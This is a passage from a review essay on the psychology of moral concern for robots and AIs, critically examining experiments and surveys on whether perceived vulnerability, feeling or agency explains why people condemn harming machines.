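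The 0.40 increase in moral concern from the autonomy text is hard to explain by a belief that Corion can feel. These participants had read that Corion has no moods or emotions and can't perceive the world around it. Some may have suspected otherwise, because the autonomy text did raise perceived sentience, but only about a tenth as much as the sentience text did. If perceived sentience were the only route to moral concern and each point of it counted equally, the autonomy text should have added roughly 0.04, a tenth of the actual increase.

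The calculation would fail if the first faint sign of feeling matters far more than later ones, as it might for a person who asks only whether there is anyone to harm. If it doesn't, people must have been responding to something other than signs of feeling. A Corion with its own goals has something to lose when the boss keeps it at work, so it may seem easy to wrong even if it can't be hurt. Participants in the sex-robot experiments may have thought about the planning robot in a similar way.

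None of the questionnaires measured how easy participants thought Corion was to harm. Pauketat and colleagues report exploratory path analyses, similar to mediation analysis, which suggested that perceived autonomy and sentience played a role in the effects. But these analyses rely on correlations between ratings that were not randomly assigned. The moral statements were also about robots and AIs in general. A participant could have felt sorry for Corion without changing her mind about other machines, so the effects on concern for Corion itself may have been larger.

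### Eleven features side by side

An experiment with four versions of one assistant can vary only two capacities. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) compared eleven features with a conjoint experiment, a method common in market research. Thirteen times, each of 1,163 American participants saw two artificial beings described side by side and chose which one it would be more morally wrong to harm.

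Every table a participant saw listed the same seven features, picked at random from the eleven. The computer set the level of each feature at random for every choice, so one being might express emotions "to a great extent" and have no physical body, while the other expressed none and had a humanlike body. Across 30,238 descriptions, the beings that expressed emotions were no more likely than the others to have a humanlike body or to behave cooperatively. Any difference in how often people chose beings with and without emotions must therefore come from the emotion row.

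The estimate for each feature is the change in the probability that people choose a being, averaged over all combinations of the other features. Expressing emotions to a great extent, compared with not at all, raised that probability by 22.1 percentage points. Since people had to choose one of every two beings, this means they picked the unemotional beings about 39% of the time and the highly emotional ones about 61%.

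| Feature, at its highest level | Effect in percentage points | Could perceived vulnerability explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 | Hardly, except as understanding of harm |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 | Yes, if people infer that it feels them |
| Recognizes emotions | 18.4 | Hardly, except as understanding of harm |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 | No obvious way |
| Has a humanlike body | 15.9 | In part, because a body can break |
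| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 | Yes, if people infer that damage hurts it |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 | Only if it seems to have aims that others can thwart |

Emotional expression fits the vulnerability hypothesis well, but it also fits another explanation. Ladak and colleagues count it among the prosocial features, with emotion recognition, cooperation and moral judgment. They think that because people see AI as threatening, they give the most moral concern to AIs with good intentions. This explanation seems more natural for cooperation than for emotional expression in general, because an AI that expresses rage or terror isn't showing goodwill. The table in the experiment didn't specify which emotions the being expressed. Splitting that row into fear, affection and anger would help distinguish the two explanations.

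The estimates for moral judgment and emotion recognition are harder to explain by perceived vulnerability. Both capacities fall under agency, which in the survey by Gray and colleagues was only weakly related to how painful respondents thought they would find it to harm a character. Here, though, they matter about as much as emotional expression. A being that makes moral judgments would understand that someone was wronging it, and this kind of vulnerability might explain the result. But a simpler explanation is that people think it is worse to harm someone good.

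A humanlike body added 15.9 points over no body, and a robotlike body added 6.6. Both kinds of body can break, so physical fragility could explain at most the 6.6 points they share. The other 9.3 come from looking human. Ladak and colleagues doubt that participants inferred a mind from the body, because the tables already listed several signs of mind. They suggest instead a bias towards things that look human. Their argument would be stronger if every table had listed all eleven features. Each left out four, so a participant who saw "human-like physical body" and no row about emotions could still have imagined that the agent had them.

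Trying to avoid damage should be the best sign of vulnerability in the list. Ladak and colleagues included it because it can indicate that an entity can be harmed and feel pain. Its effect was only about half that of moral judgment. The feature is ambiguous, however, because a being that is always on guard against damage seems to have something to fear but may also be harder to hurt than one that doesn't notice danger.

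Participants were more likely to choose artificial beings meant for companionship than those meant to work for a business, provide entertainment or serve as the subject of scientific experiments. The experimental subject is presumably the least protected of the four. If lack of protection increased concern by itself, we might expect people to choose it most often, but they chose it 8.2 points less often than the companion.

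All these estimates are based on which of two beings participants said it was worse to harm. Participants had to pick one even if they thought it acceptable to harm either, so choosing the more emotional being doesn't show that they had any concern for it. Ladak and colleagues also worded the features as behavior, such as "expresses emotions", because some people believe that an AI can't feel anything, so it is unclear how many participants thought that an AI that expresses emotions also feels them. When the researchers asked another 20 people to explain their choices, almost half said they had picked beings whose features made them seem more human.

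### Sacrificing a robot and striking one

Sari Nijssen of Radboud University, Markus Paulus of LMU in Munich and their colleagues asked people whether they would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people, according to LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019). The individual was a human, a humanoid robot or a robot that plainly looked like a machine. Some participants first read a story in which the robot was compassionate, or had perceptions, experiences and thoughts of its own.

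The more human the robot seemed, the less willing people were to sacrifice it. LMU reports that many participants were prepared to let injured humans die or come to harm rather than sacrifice the robot. Participants give nothing up when they rate how wrong an act is, but to spare the robot here, they had to put it ahead of human lives, though only imaginary ones.

The stories again changed several things at once. Radboud University's summary, *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), lists thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions together. Pain would make the robot easier to hurt, while compassion would make it more admirable. The injured people also remained anonymous, so a story could have favored the robot simply because it was the only individual participants knew anything about. However, Paulus stresses that attributing feelings to the robot mattered in particular, and the effect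 was larger for feelings than for agency. This makes it less likely that just any story would have had the same effect.

In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) compared a story that gave a robot feelings with one that did not. They asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small robotic toy that looks like an insect. An experimenter then handed each person a mallet and asked them to strike the toy. A third of the participants had read that the Hexbug was called Frank, that his favorite color was red, and that he had been excited since playing with some other bugs. Another third had read that "this object" had been around the lab for months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest had read no story.

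People waited an average of 3.53 seconds before striking a robot without a story, 5.44 seconds before striking Frank, and 6.06 seconds before striking the object that had got out. The difference between the two stories wasn't significant, so describing Frank as excited and friendly didn't make people hesitate measurably longer than describing an object with an eventful past and no stated feelings.

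But the evidence is thin. Darling and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and obtained p-values just under .05 for each story. Ordinary two-tailed tests would give about .09. The effect was much clearer when the Hexbug was still (6.45 seconds with a story and 2.58 without) and close to zero when it moved.

People can also hesitate for many other reasons, including surprise at the request or worry about breaking an expensive device. Darling and colleagues tried to rule out worry about the device's value by measuring empathic concern, a general tendency to feel compassion for others. People who scored high on it waited 6.39 seconds, compared with 3.55 seconds for people who scored low. Among participants who saw a motionless Hexbug, those with higher empathic concern hesitated longer only if they had read a story. This supports Schein and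 Gray's point that an observer has to care about a victim before its vulnerability makes a difference. It isn't conclusive, because participants answered the empathy questions after being asked to hit the toy, and those who had just hit it may have described themselves as less compassionate than they would have beforehand.

### Pleas and cries

A robot can also say that it has feelings. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week's activities and playing a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the robot, then announced over a loudspeaker that participants could switch it off if they liked. Nao begged a randomly chosen half of the participants not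 to and said it was scared that "it will not brighten up again".

Of the 43 people who heard the robot, Nao, plead not to be switched off, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear the plea. The difference of 28 percentage points is uncertain because the sample is small (the range is roughly 13 to 42 points), but it is unlikely to be due to chance. Most people still switched Nao off, but those who heard the plea took longer to do so (10.0 seconds, compared with 4.7).

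Horstmann and colleagues also varied how Nao behaved beforehand. It joked with some participants and said it liked sunshine and looked forward to its birthday, while with others it kept strictly to the task. The chatty robot seemed to have tastes and feelings, and people liked it more, but they weren't significantly more likely to leave it on. People were apparently swayed less by a general impression that the robot had an inner life than by its statement that being switched off would frighten or harm it. However, only 14 people left the robot on, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

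Nao's plea expressed both a refusal and a fear, and participants responded to each. One explained that Nao "said he does not want to be switched off", which is a reason to respect its wishes. Another felt sorry for it because it was scared of not waking up again, which is much closer to perceived vulnerability. Others were curious about what the robot would do next, were afraid of doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had a choice. If Nao had said only "I would rather stay on" to some participants and only "I am scared" to others, the difference between the groups would have shown how much the fear contributed.

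People hesitated longest, at 14.4 seconds, when a robot that had been strictly functional suddenly pleaded for itself. Horstmann and colleagues think the emotional outburst clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot. If so, surprise caused some of the delay, and it may also have caused some of the delay before people struck Frank with the mallet.

A robot can also express distress by crying out, without refusing anything. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes an experiment by Wieringa in which people could either do a boring task or shake a robot. They readily shook a silent robot, but most chose the boring task once the robot made pitiful sounds. Sparing the robot meant accepting the boring task, although some participants may have done so to avoid an unpleasant noise.

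### Arguing for digital humans

All these experiments depend on participants accepting, at least for a while, that a machine might feel. An online study of 400 Americans shows that many people don't readily accept this. The researchers asked participants to imagine digital humans, which are exact computer simulations of people's bodies and brains, and told them that these would have the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans. On a scale where 100 meant as capable of suffering as a typical human, participants still gave digital humans an average of 53.7, compared with 87.3 for chimpanzees.

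If readers discount a direct statement by nearly half, they probably believed that the sentient Corion and the emotional George felt much less than the descriptions claimed. A weak effect on moral concern may then reflect disbelief more than how much people care for beings they really think can suffer.

Each participant then had a four-round conversation intended to change these beliefs. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, was instructed to argue either that harming a digital human is as bad as harming a biological one or that the same is true of chimpanzees. Afterward, participants saw their earlier ratings and could revise them. Among those who discussed digital humans, the average ratings changed as follows.

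| Rating of digital humans, from 0 to 100 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad it is to harm them | 44.4 | 56.9 | +12.5 |
| Capacity for suffering | 53.7 | 63.7 | +10.0 |
| Intelligence | 76.6 | 80.3 | +3.7 |

Concern did rise with perceived sentience. Across all the ratings in the study, each extra point of perceived capacity for suffering was associated with 0.65 more points of badness, compared with 0.12 for each extra point of perceived intelligence.

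The researchers also ran a mediation analysis on the changes. They report an indirect effect through perceived sentience of 5.92 points for chimpanzees and 0.60 for digital humans, but the labels appear to be swapped. The conversations raised concern for chimpanzees by only 3.7 points in total, which is less than the reported indirect effect. If the 5.92 points belonged to digital humans, they would account for a little under half of the 12.5-point rise in concern for that group. They would also be close to the effect expected from the 10-point rise in perceived sentience and the slope of 0.65.

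Even with the labels corrected, the experiment doesn't manipulate perceived sentience alone. GPT-4o's task was to change the moral judgment, and it could appeal to fairness or consistency as well as suffering. A participant persuaded by an argument about fairness might then have raised her sentience rating to match, since both of her earlier answers were on the screen. The researchers expect that some participants changed their answers to please them. A better test would have the model argue only about whether digital humans can suffer, and would ask the moral question some days later.

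### A robot that feels but is hard to hurt

None of these experiments makes an artificial agent easier or harder to harm while keeping what it is said to feel the same. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* comes closest. In two online experiments, the first with 559 people, it separately varied whether a robot had a mind and whether participants saw it in a harmful situation. This separates harm from mind, but a robot being harmed is not necessarily easy to harm. Another limitation is that the outcomes were empathy and likeability, and people can feel for a robot or like it without thinking that anyone has wronged it.

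The gap matters because there may be a simpler explanation than the vulnerability hypothesis, which is that people condemn the mistreatment of a robot because they think it can feel. If descriptions make a robot vulnerable only by giving it feelings, the two explanations predict the same results, and "vulnerability" may just be another name for perceived experience.

An experiment could separate the effects of pain and lasting damage by varying whether a robot can be restored after an attack. All participants would read that the robot feels the same pain during the attack. Half would also read that its owner can restore it completely from a backup, and the other half would read that any damage is permanent. If the backup made the attack seem much less wrong, lasting damage must matter in addition to pain.

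Backups also complicate these experiments. A robot that its owner can restore may seem more like a computer file and less like an individual, and some readers may see the restored robot as only a replacement for the one that suffered. The owner also loses less in the attack. Leaving backups out of one version wouldn't solve the problem, because people know that software can be copied and may assume a backup exists unless the text rules it out.

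A backup also changes how much harm the attack does, as persistent pain signals would for George. To vary only how easily a robot can be harmed, researchers would need two robots that suffer equally. Suppose one robot feels pain at a light knock and the other only when something sharp cuts into it, but both can feel equally intense pain. Dr. Richardson then stabs both with a scalpel, and participants read that both feel the same severe pain and need the same repairs. The first robot is easier to hurt, but the stabbing harms both equally.

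If people condemned Richardson more for stabbing the sensitive robot, vulnerability would matter in addition to feeling and damage. If they condemned him equally, the earlier effects of feeling would still stand, but there would be little reason to attribute them to vulnerability. Some participants would probably infer that a robot that winces at every knock also feels more, and the experiment, like the earlier ones, could not then separate vulnerability from feeling. The researchers would have to test the descriptions on a separate group first and revise them until the robots seemed to feel the same amount but differed in how easily they could be hurt.

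## Surveys of who is thought able to suffer and who is owed concern

Most of the robots in the experiments so far exist only in stories. In surveys, researchers can ask about systems that people may know, such as ChatGPT or a robot vacuum cleaner, and compare the answers with ratings of animals, objects and humans. But they don't randomly assign any of these systems' features, so they can only check whether ratings of feeling and ratings of moral concern are correlated.

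Surveys can compare entities to see whether those that seem to feel more also receive more concern on average. Gray and colleagues did this in 2007 when they correlated the perceived experience of thirteen characters with people's reluctance to harm them. Surveys can also compare people, to see whether someone who sees more feeling in ChatGPT than her neighbor does also shows more concern for it. Path b in a mediation analysis is this second kind of comparison, since it uses differences among readers of the same description.

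A strong correlation in one comparison need not appear in the other. Suppose Ann and Ben rate three entities from 0 to 100.

| Entity | Ann: feeling | Ann: concern | Ben: feeling | Ben: concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Robot puppy | 25 | 25 | 15 | 35 |
| Cat | 90 | 80 | 80 | 90 |

Ann and Ben both show more concern for the entities they think feel more, so average concern and average perceived feeling rise together almost perfectly across the three entities. But for each entity, Ann sees more feeling than Ben does and shows less concern. Perhaps Ben was brought up to be careful with everything. The reverse can also happen. If ten chatbots all seem equally unfeeling on average, comparing them can't show any link between perceived feeling and concern, yet the few people who do see feeling in them may be the ones who want to protect them.

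Neither correlation establishes a cause. A cat differs from a vacuum cleaner in being alive, warm and hard for its owner to replace, and any of these could make harming it seem worse. Ann and Ben differ in upbringing and perhaps in how they use rating scales. In both comparisons, concern could also lead people to see more feeling.

### ChatGPT, a rock and a river

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 975 Americans about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Each participant saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 of the 26. Two questions on experience covered how much the entity can feel pain and pleasure, whether physical or emotional. Two on moral concern covered how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much it deserves to be treated with moral concern. Answers ran from 0 to 100.

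Participants saw very little feeling in any AI. Average ratings of feeling ranged from 4.86 for the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to 16.87 for Jennie, a robotic puppy made to comfort people. ChatGPT's rating did not differ significantly from a rock's. Average ratings of moral concern were higher and more spread out, from 18.41 for the Roomba to 35.92 for Jennie. An adult human averaged about 96 on both measures.

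Scores for perceived feeling and moral concern can't be compared directly, because the two scales use the same numbers but different units. A feeling score of 5 doesn't necessarily justify a concern score of 5, and even the rock received 11.74 points of concern. The scores therefore don't show that people give AI systems more concern than their perceived feelings would justify. Comparing pairs of entities is more informative, because both entities in a pair are rated on the same two scales.

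| Pair | Which seems to feel more? | Which receives more concern? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and a rock | No significant difference | ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT and Siri | No significant difference | ChatGPT |
| Replika (a companion chatbot) and a self-driving Tesla | Replika | The Tesla |
| Jennie and a river | Jennie | The river |

The columns for perceived experience and moral concern don't agree in every row, so the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which being vulnerable just means being able to feel, can't explain the whole ranking. The differences are mostly small, but the river is far ahead of Jennie in moral concern.

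Other kinds of vulnerability, such as a river's to pollution or a Tesla's to breaking, might explain moral concern better. Ladak and colleagues point out that the four AIs with the most moral concern all have bodies: Jennie, the humanoid robot Sophia, the four-legged robot Spot and the Tesla. However, the Roomba has a body too, and it came last. Participants may also have been thinking of losses to other people, since a Tesla is expensive and may have passengers in it, and people drink from rivers. The researchers accept that their questions can't fully separate concern for a machine from concern about its owner's property, although a supplementary analysis led them to think that concern about property is unlikely to explain the findings. They didn't ask how easy each entity is to harm, so the survey can't show whether fragility explains the remaining differences in moral concern.

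The averages also don't show how much people disagree. An average of 5 can mean that everyone answered 5, or that ninety people answered 0 and ten answered 50. Ladak and colleagues cite an earlier US survey in which 10% of people believed that ChatGPT was sentient and 20% believed that some existing AI was.

People who perceive more experience in an AI than others do also tend to show it more moral concern. In a regression that Ladak and colleagues ran on 6,895 ratings of the 14 AIs, each extra point of perceived experience was associated with 0.43 more points of moral concern, and each extra point of perceived agency with 0.20 more. The model gives each AI its own baseline. With almost 500 ratings per AI, these baselines absorb nearly all of the average differences between AIs, such as between a Roomba and a Jennie, so the slope of 0.43 comes almost entirely from differences in how people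 rated the same AI.

That slope is too shallow to explain the differences in concern between the machines. Jennie's lead of 12 points over the Roomba in experience predicts a lead of about 5 points in concern, but her actual lead is 17.5. Agency can't explain the rest, because Jennie had the lowest agency rating of all 14 AIs. Even if the whole slope were causal, about 70% of the difference in concern between these two robots would have some other source. The slope may well be overestimated, since participants answered all the questions about an entity on one page.

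Agency and experience together accounted for 18% of the variation in concern for the AIs. When the researchers added the 12 other entities, and a term for whether an entity was an AI, the figure rose to 48%. Much of this increase probably comes from the wider range of entities, from plates to people, since including an entity such as a chimpanzee can strengthen the correlation between feeling and concern.

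The larger model also predicts 17.7 points less moral concern for AIs than for other entities when agency and experience are both zero. This gap looks like a penalty for being artificial, similar to the speciesism that De Freitas and colleagues describe, but AIs don't seem to be penalized relative to a rock. The model's starting point for the other entities is 32.5, far above the rock's actual 11.74, probably because the river and the corporation raise it. People credited those two with little or no feeling but with moderate or high moral standing.

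Another result is more favorable to the hypothesis. The link between perceived experience and moral concern was somewhat stronger for AIs than for the other entities. Ladak and colleagues suggest that feeling may matter especially for AIs because people think they lack it. Another possible explanation is that concern for humans and the more familiar animals is already so high that slightly higher ratings of their capacity to feel can't raise it further.

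### Science fiction fans

In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) tested which of more than a dozen traits and attitudes, such as openness to experience and a preference for social hierarchy, predicted moral concern for AIs among 300 Americans. The strongest predictors were substratism (prejudice against AIs because they aren't made of biological material), identifying as a science fiction fan, techno-animism (the belief that technological objects have a soul, a life force or some degree of personhood) and positive emotions towards AIs.

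Confounding is a problem for comparisons between people. A science fiction fan, for example, has probably watched several films in which a robot turns out to have feelings and the humans who mistreat it are the villains. She may have learned from these films both that robots can feel and that mistreating them is wrong, in which case her belief in their feelings needn't be what produces her concern. Positive emotions towards AIs could also cause both the belief and the concern.

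Substratism is less informative because people who are prejudiced against AIs will naturally show them little moral concern, so a correlation between the two is nearly true by definition. Techno-animism may be part of the mediator, because believing that a machine has a soul is very close to attributing a mind to it.

Pauketat and Anthis also counted mind perception among their measures of moral consideration, alongside support for AI rights and donations to charities. Their outcome therefore includes something the vulnerability hypothesis treats as a cause. A researcher who used their combined measures as the outcome and perceived mind as the mediator would find a strong indirect effect partly because the mediator is also part of the outcome. Their factor analysis gives a reason to keep mind perception out of the outcome, since it formed a separate dimension from the two others, which they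 call psychological expansion and practical consideration.

Their participants attributed more emotional capacity to future AIs than to current ones, and valued future AIs more as feeling entities. Perceived feeling and moral value again rose together. But people probably imagine future AIs as different in other ways too, perhaps as cleverer, more humanlike or more a part of everyday life.

### Growing out of it

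Young children are more willing than adults to believe that a robot can feel. If perceived feeling produces moral concern, concern should fall as children lose that belief. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom tested this prediction in three experiments with children and one with adults, reported in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*.

In the first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard about Drew, who was a boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear. A boy called Matt pushed Drew to the ground and called him a mean name. The children rated how much this hurt Drew and how much trouble Matt should get into, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot). They also rated Drew's mental capacities. In the second experiment, 156 adults answered the same questions. The table shows how much lower the robot and the bear scored than the boy.

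| Rating | Robot, children | Robot, adults | Bear, children | Bear, adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | −0.74 | −2.29 | −1.24 | −2.34 |
| Agency | −0.07 | −0.70 | −1.37 | −2.15 |
| How much it hurt Drew | −0.37 | −1.51 | −0.73 | −1.40 |
| Punishment Matt deserved | −0.15 | −0.37 | −1.02 | −0.93 |

The adults thought Matt had hurt the robot far less than he had hurt the boy, and no more than he had hurt the bear. Yet they wanted to punish him only slightly less for attacking the robot than for attacking the boy, and much less for attacking the bear than for attacking either of them. By a rough calculation, the 0.56-point difference in punishment between the robot and the bear is unlikely to be due to chance. Perceived hurt can't explain it, because the adults thought he had hurt the robot and the bear almost equally.

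In both age groups, the punishment ratings resemble the agency ratings more than the experience ratings. The sex robot that could plan and the autonomous Corion also gained protection without being described as having feelings. But three victims are very few for a comparison between entities. The punishment ratings may also reflect that a humanoid robot costs more than a teddy bear, or that it seems odd to get into trouble for calling a bear names.

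The question about hurt is also limited because it is about how much damage Matt did, while vulnerability is how easily someone could do it. Reinecke and colleagues noticed a different problem, that a child may believe an entity can suffer without caring that it does. In their third experiment, they therefore asked 148 children aged 5 to 10 whether it was okay to push Drew, and every child judged all three victims.

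Relative to the boy, older children attributed less feeling to the robot than younger children did and, to a lesser degree, less agency. They also found it more acceptable to attack the robot, relative to attacking the boy. Children's ratings of feeling (0.24) predicted how acceptable they found the attacks better than their ratings of agency (0.13) did.

The hypothesis predicts these results, but age could explain both the denial of robot feelings and the acceptance of pushing robots. Between five and ten, children learn how machines work, play less make-believe and pick up adult opinions about what matters, and any of these changes could affect both judgments. The experiment compared children of different ages rather than following the same children over time, so it can't show whether a child who stops believing in a robot's feelings then stops caring about it.

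In the fourth experiment, another 151 children each received four tokens, which they could exchange for a prize or give away to a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. Older children gave less to the robot, relative to the boy, than younger ones did. Reinecke and colleagues then adjusted for the recipient to compare children with one another. Children who attributed more experience gave more (0.12), as did those who attributed more agency (0.11), but both results were only just significant.

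The researchers had hoped that asking young children to make a real sacrifice, by giving away tokens, would show whether they only pretend that robots matter. They concede that it didn't settle the question. Some children gave tokens to the rock, and an experimenter was watching, which may have made all the children more generous. Giving tokens is also an odd test of vulnerability, since an entity can be easy to hurt and have no use for a prize.

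### Flags, police officers and coral reefs

None of these surveys asked people directly how vulnerable an AI is, but research on American politics already has questions that could be used to do so. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) report twelve studies of what they call assumptions of vulnerability. They measure these by asking how far a target is *especially* vulnerable to harm, mistreatment and victimization. An earlier manuscript described eight studies and a pilot, in which Womick and colleagues tested whether people's answers to the questions differed between an orphan and a professional wrestler.

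*New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first main study in which 400 people judged six scenarios, such as students burning an American flag or officials detaining illegal immigrants at the border. Participants' views of how vulnerable the flag or the immigrants were predicted their moral judgments better than their politics did.

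The later studies grouped targets into four clusters. Liberals rated the environment and "the othered", such as immigrants and transgender people, as more vulnerable than conservatives did. Conservatives gave higher ratings to the powerful, such as police officers, and to the divine. These differences also appeared when 403 people read only abstract definitions of the clusters, so they aren't just reactions to politically charged words. In another study, 186 people chose which real charity in each pair would receive money, and they tended to favor the cluster they saw as more vulnerable.

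A comparison of entities can find near consensus even when a comparison of the people rating them finds a political divide. Extreme liberals and extreme conservatives both thought transgender people and immigrants were more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives, but liberals saw larger differences in vulnerability between these groups.

Womick and colleagues think their measure has an advantage over moral foundations theory. Researchers using that theory's questionnaire collect moral judgments about topics such as sex and religion, then use them to explain moral judgments about the same topics. Assumptions of vulnerability are beliefs about the world, so they could actually explain moral judgments. In one study with 484 participants, these assumptions predicted political positions on issues involving the environment and marginalized groups much better than moral foundations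 did.

The moral overtones of "mistreatment" reduce this advantage. Dolan reports that the ratings were highly stable when 920 people completed them twice, a week apart, but stable ratings could still reflect people's existing moral attitudes. For example, a patriot's love of the flag would be just as strong a week later, and it could lead him both to rate the flag as vulnerable and to condemn flag-burning each time.

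An experiment with 506 participants provides better evidence. They all read about a wealthy executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. Some then wrote about how the homeless person might be vulnerable, others wrote about how the executive might be, and a control group wrote nothing. Writing about the homeless person made the refusal seem more immoral, and writing about the executive made it seem less immoral. The effort of writing can't explain these opposite effects, because both groups wrote. Soter and colleagues also report experimental evidence that perceived vulnerability or welfare matters in judgments about harming refugees and citizens.

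For human victims, there is some causal evidence for the second arrow, from perceived vulnerability to moral judgment. This evidence has the usual weakness of experiments on mediators, since spending a few minutes on someone's troubles also arouses sympathy and hints at what the researchers expect. The executive's case adds a complication because he is the culprit, and a culprit who seems vulnerable gets less blame. If a lonely teenager screams abuse at a chatbot, people may go easy on him because he seems vulnerable, and their ratings of the chatbot's vulnerability would not measure that.

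In a University at Buffalo news article (Manne, 2026), Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, says that messages about a target's vulnerability "could meaningfully shift" people's judgments. It is unknown whether that extends to machines. None of the four clusters covers artificial agents, and none of the targets Dolan names is an artificial agent. The closest target to one is probably the American flag, an artifact without a nervous system. In preliminary studies, people who thought the flag was highly vulnerable gave it higher moral status. Womick and colleagues also expected these people to attribute more life and mind to it. If they don't, perceived vulnerability can support moral concern even for things people don't think can feel, which might also help explain the cases of the Tesla and the river.

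The obvious next survey would ask people the vulnerability questions about the entities that Ladak and colleagues used. It should ask about fragility, pain and lack of protection separately, and replace "mistreatment" with a word that doesn't imply wrongdoing. If people rated the Tesla and the river high on fragility and the Roomba low, a broader notion of vulnerability would explain some of the moral concern that perceived experience can't. But they may not rate the Roomba low, since it doesn't seem particularly sturdy.

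### Asking again

Ratings of ChatGPT reflect what people knew of it at the time. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw more mind in it after reading its answers to just three prompts. In their own survey, participants who were more familiar with AI showed slightly more moral concern for it, by 1.84 points for each extra point of familiarity, after controlling for perceived agency and experience. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then and many more people use them, so ChatGPT's rating, at the level of a rock, may not last.

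Repeating the survey with new participants would show whether the averages have changed. If perceived experience and moral concern had both risen, that would do little to support the hypothesis, because years of living with chatbots could raise each separately. A rise in perceived experience without a rise in concern would be more informative, because it would count against the hypothesis.

Surveying the *same* participants again would be more useful, because researchers could look at how much each person's answers changed. Ben's dislike of breaking things is presumably the same in both years, so it would not affect the change in his answers. Researchers could then test whether people who came to see more feeling in ChatGPT also became more concerned for it. A year of friendly conversations could still raise both ratings. With three or more rounds, researchers could also check which rating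 usually changes first. The rounds would need to be months apart, since opinions about vulnerability hardly change in a week.

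## Studies of robot abuse and the reasons people give

Some people condemn kicking a robot even though they think it can't be hurt. If moral concern depends on perceived vulnerability, they should see little wrong with the kick. They may be thinking of the robot's owner or the character of the person kicking it, or they may sense a vulnerability in the robot that they would deny if asked.

### The same kick for a man and a robot

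In 2019 the special-effects company Corridor Digital published a video that seemed to show engineers kicking Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, interfering with its work and eventually shooting at it, until it turned on them. The robot was a computer animation laid over the movements of a human actor. Because the company still had the footage of the actor, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, could compare the same abuse against a human and against a robot.

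They cut each version into 16 clips. The engineers abuse the victim in 14 of them, and the victim fights back in the other two. Each of 166 people watched one version and rated how acceptable the behavior in each clip was, on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" (1) through "discretionary" (4) to "required" (7). The main analysis leaves out 39 people who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic.

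Ratings of the abuse averaged 2.40 when the victim was human and 2.53 when it was a robot, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference wasn't significant (p = .275) and didn't vary significantly from clip to clip.

This fits poorly with the vulnerability hypothesis. Ladak and colleagues found in a survey that people see far more feeling in humans than in machines, so if the hypothesis is right, replacing a man with a robot should reduce condemnation much more than adding a few sentences about a robot's moods increases it.

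But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference. By a rough calculation, its results are consistent with abuse of the robot being anywhere from 0.1 points less acceptable to 0.4 points more acceptable than abuse of the man. Roughly six in ten experiments like this one would fail to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which is about as large as the effect of describing Corion as sentient.

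The exclusions also reduced the difference, which was 0.20 points (p = .076) with all 166 people included. Judging from the published averages, the excluded people who saw the robot rated its abuse at about 3.0, compared with 2.53 for those who were kept. The excluded group as a whole was also less inclined to attribute minds to things such as fish and the environment. The main analysis may therefore have left out some of the people who were least troubled by robot abuse.

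Even the viewers who remained disagreed more about the robot than about the man. The standard deviation was 0.80 for the robot and 0.49 for the man, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This could mean that some viewers saw the robot as a victim and others didn't.

Each participant saw only one kind of victim, so "unacceptable" may have meant "unacceptable as a way to treat a robot". Someone can call both shoving a colleague and shoving a robot unacceptable without thinking they are equally bad. If the same people watched both versions, they would have to use a single standard, but they might also guess the purpose of the experiment.

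The human version may also have looked staged. The actor moved stiffly to match the animation, and 23 people who saw him called the footage unrealistic, compared with 11 of those who saw the robot. If some of the remaining viewers suspected that he was acting, they may have condemned his tormentors less, which could have hidden an effect of his greater vulnerability.

Bartneck and Keijsers think people probably judged the two victims alike because the robot seemed humanlike. They argue that participants who believed it had no feelings should have rated its abuse as less immoral, and that this didn't happen. They assume that perceived feeling drives the moral judgment, which is the point in question. They asked participants how much mind the victim had, but report only that the scale was reliable. The similar judgments would count against the vulnerability hypothesis if participants saw much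 less mind in the robot, but not if they saw about as much mind in both victims.

### When the victim hits back

In the last two clips, the victim tears a hockey stick out of an engineer's hands and later hits and kicks the engineers. Participants rated this 3.74 (close to "discretionary") when a man did it and 2.99 ("frowned upon") when a robot did it (p = .003).

In a mediation analysis, how abusive the response seemed accounted for most of this difference. Participants rated the robot's response 1.08 points more abusive than the man's, and each additional point of abusiveness went with an acceptability rating 0.51 points lower. The indirect effect was therefore about −0.55, out of a total effect of −0.74. The remaining direct effect of −0.19 wasn't significant, so Bartneck and Keijsers called this "full mediation".

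But calling an act abusive is already close to calling it unacceptable. Bartneck and Keijsers relied on this closeness to defend using only one question about acceptability. They showed that the answers correlated strongly (above 0.63) with ratings of abusiveness, violence and intent to harm. If that correlation shows that the ratings capture much the same judgment, abusiveness can't do much to explain acceptability. The analysis mostly shows that people judged the robot more harshly on two similar questions.

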